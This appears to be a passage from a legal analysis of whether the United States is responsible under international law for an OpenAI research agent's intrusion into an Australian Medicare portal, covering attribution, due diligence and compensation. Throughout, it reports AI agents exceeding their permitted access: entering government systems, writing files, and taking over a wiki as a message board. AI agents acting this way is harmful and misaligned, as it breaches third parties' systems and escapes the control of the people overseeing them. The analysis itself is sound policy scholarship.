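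Australia's strongest argument is that the agent wrote files to the server, whereas a spy who only reads leaves it unchanged. However, OpenAI's September email described a small test file, which is a weak basis for a claim between states. Albanese said on 24 September that investigators were still looking into what the agent had written, so a more serious finding could strengthen the argument. A human rights claim based on privacy is available only if the investigation finds personal data.

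Because OpenAI ran the agent, not an American agency, Australia would have to argue that the United States failed to prevent the intrusion. The United States denies that due diligence is a general legal duty in cyberspace, while Australia accepts that a state should take reasonable steps against a wrongful act that it knows about and can end. Even Australia's standard does not favour it here, because the intrusion lasted roughly an hour and OpenAI itself did not identify it until August. That standard also covers only wrongful acts, so the dispute over sovereignty matters here too. If an American agency was free to do what the agent did, OpenAI could hardly have violated Australia's rights by doing it.

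The no-harm principle mainly concerns physical harm, so it fits copied statistics even less well. On the published facts, the United States probably broke no obligation. Someone who holds the French view of sovereignty and also accepts a broad duty of prevention could disagree, but would still have to show what American officials should have known.

### Was the United States directing OpenAI?

Nothing public suggests that a state was behind the agent's entry into the portal. A question about spending on skin medicines is the kind a customer might ask a chatbot, and Albanese traced the run to OpenAI's research team. A journalist at the press conference asked whether a state actor might be involved, but neither government has produced any sign of one.

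OpenAI had already agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems, but that agreement would not be enough under Article 8 of the ILC Articles. Australia would need to link American officials to this particular run. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* reports that agents also infiltrated sites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. A government can have its own websites tested, so this does not rule out direction by American officials, but it fits much better with OpenAI having lost track of its agents.

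Article 11 does not help Australia either. No American official has publicly claimed the access as the government's own or said that the agent was right to take the files. President Trump attacked calls for a brake on AI in his UN speech that September, but that position on regulation is too general to count as adopting a particular intrusion.

### What did American officials know?

On 18 June OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, so it could not have told anyone. A regulator would have struggled to find out alone, given that by October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents. An American official could have known about the Medicare intrusion in June only through some other route, and there is no evidence of one.

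Australia would therefore have to rely on general warnings. Agents from Anthropic and Google had already entered outside systems by then, but neither company had disclosed it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI also said nothing for weeks about agents that had taken over the site as a message board. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) places that episode in the spring. These events show that the danger was real in June, but they hardly show that Washington knew of it.

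The official warning closest to this case came five days after the intrusion. The American Hospital Association reported on 23 June that cybersecurity agencies had issued a joint statement on AI and rising cyber risk (AHA, 2026). The agencies advised organisations to patch faster, replace old systems and tighten control over who can log in. The association's adviser, John Riggi, read the statement as a warning about hostile attackers who use AI. A government could expect such attacks without expecting an AI research assistant to break into a health portal while looking up a spending figure.

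American officials may have known more in private, since Vinh Nguyen has said that specialists expected an incident before July. That would support Australia's case if OpenAI had been running a hacking test with weakened safeguards. It gives less support for a research task, which looked harmless when the company set it. The June evidence probably falls short of the Srebrenica standard.

The better criticism is that the United States had set up its rules in a way that kept it from learning of the Medicare intrusion. Since nobody was hurt, California's reporting law may not have required OpenAI to report the intrusion even after the company had documented it. But this criticism depends on states having a general duty to regulate AI laboratories in advance, which is the most contested part of the law on cyberspace.

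By August, the July disclosures had made the general danger public and OpenAI had identified the Medicare incident. The weakness in the portal was apparently still open, since Services Australia confirmed it only on 15 September. If an American agency had learned of the weakness in those weeks, Australia could have invoked *Corfu Channel* to argue that the United States should have warned it. OpenAI said in early September that it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies around the world on such incidents, but it has not said publicly that any American agency knew about the Medicare incident before the Australian government did.

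Washington's later measures, an accord with six companies on 29 September and guidance on control incidents in October, were mostly voluntary. They came too late to affect the June run but are relevant to later ones. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had just alerted New South Wales to another hack, and had done so within 48 hours. Little is public about that incident. If the intrusion took place after July, American officials could no longer call the general danger unforeseeable, although OpenAI's quick notice would reduce their responsibility.

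### Was there harm to compensate?

Marles called the impact "relatively minor", and Albanese said much the same in November. Australia still had costs, because Services Australia had to investigate and repair its system, the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber intelligence agency) helped with the forensic work, and the government had to review its procedures. Canada's claim over Cosmos 954 is comparable because it was mostly for searching and cleaning up. If Australia, like Canada, left out staff costs that it would have paid anyway, its claim would shrink considerably, since salaried officials did much of the work.

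The United States would also point to the portal, a legacy system. Gallagher has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform, and Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. Under Article 39, a court could reduce compensation if Australian negligence had contributed to the injury, though the portal's age gave nobody the right to enter it.

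If Australia did prove a breach, the natural remedy would be satisfaction, so the United States might acknowledge the wrong and perhaps promise better supervision. OpenAI's apology would not count as satisfaction because the company does not speak for the American state, but it has removed much of the practical reason for Australia to ask for it.

### Whom Australia blamed

Australia directed its public complaint at OpenAI. Marles said the incident "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. He was referring to Australian law, which prohibits computer intrusion. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said policymakers should consider enforcing existing laws on unauthorised intrusion before writing new ones.

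Nobody has done so. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no current law. The government has not gone that far publicly. In November, a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges for that reason, and he did not answer directly.

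There is no public sign that Australia raised the matter with Washington as a legal question. Albanese announced the breach while in the United States for the UN General Assembly, and the American he reported confronting was Altman. Neither his opening statement nor the reported November announcements accused the American government of anything. Diplomats may have discussed it privately. Australia's nearest step at the international level was to join more than 20 countries in a statement calling for global AI standards and human control, which proposed new rules rather than making a claim under existing ones.

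Australia's silence does not show that it thinks the United States had no duty. In its 2018 conclusions on identifying customary law, the International Law Commission said that a failure to react can be evidence of what states accept as law, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. Here the damage was small, the facts arrived late, the host was Australia's main ally, and Australia had already irritated Washington with its rules for social media companies. Any of these would explain the silence.

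The Australian response is better evidence of how governments prefer to handle such cases, which is to go to the company first and then legislate. One proposal from the rapid review is a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. This is close to due diligence, except that the company owes the duty and an Australian court would enforce it. But Australian police could not search OpenAI's offices in San Francisco without American consent, so such a law would still depend on the host state's co-operation.

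Australia may have another reason for caution. Its government wants AI companies to train models in Australia, partly because it expects to gain more access to them and influence. If they did, Australia would be a host state itself, and any strict rule it had urged on the United States would also apply to laboratories in Australia.

### Three changes to the facts

Suppose an American defence agency had hired OpenAI to research Australian health spending. If the agency had told the company to obtain figures that Australia does not publish, the intrusion would be an act of the United States under Article 8, because breaking in would be part of carrying out the instruction. If it had asked only for published statistics, the United States could say that the agent went beyond a lawful instruction. Australia would then have to show that officials had effective control of the agent's run or that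 the intrusion was incidental to the mission. If the agency's own staff had operated the model, the act could be attributed more simply under Article 4. Even then, the United States could accept that the act was its own but deny that it unlawfully violated Australia's sovereignty, which is roughly how states treat spying.

Now suppose there was no contract, but OpenAI had warned a federal agency in early June that this model was getting around blocks on foreign government websites and that more runs would follow, and the agency did nothing. The United States would then have had specific knowledge and time to act, as Albania did. It could have asked OpenAI to pause the runs, or told Australia. This change would most improve a claim for failure to prevent, although Australia would still need to establish that a duty existed and that the access violated its rights. A warning in mid-August would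 help less. It would have come too late to prevent the June intrusion, so Australia's complaint would concern the four weeks its server stayed exposed after the warning. Australia would get little or no compensation unless somebody had used the weakness in that time.

Finally, suppose the files the agent wrote had spread to hospital systems and patients had died. The dispute over sovereignty would matter far less, because even governments that tolerate remote access would find it hard to defend an operation that disabled hospitals. The no-harm principle would become relevant, and Australia could claim large losses. But the deaths would not make OpenAI's conduct attributable to the United States, or prove that officials in Washington should have foreseen them on 18 June. If the United States had neither given instructions nor received a warning, Australia would have a very strong case that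 someone should compensate it, but a much weaker case that the United States had broken the law. The deaths would probably change the diplomacy first, because a phone call from the prime minister to Altman would hardly be an adequate response.
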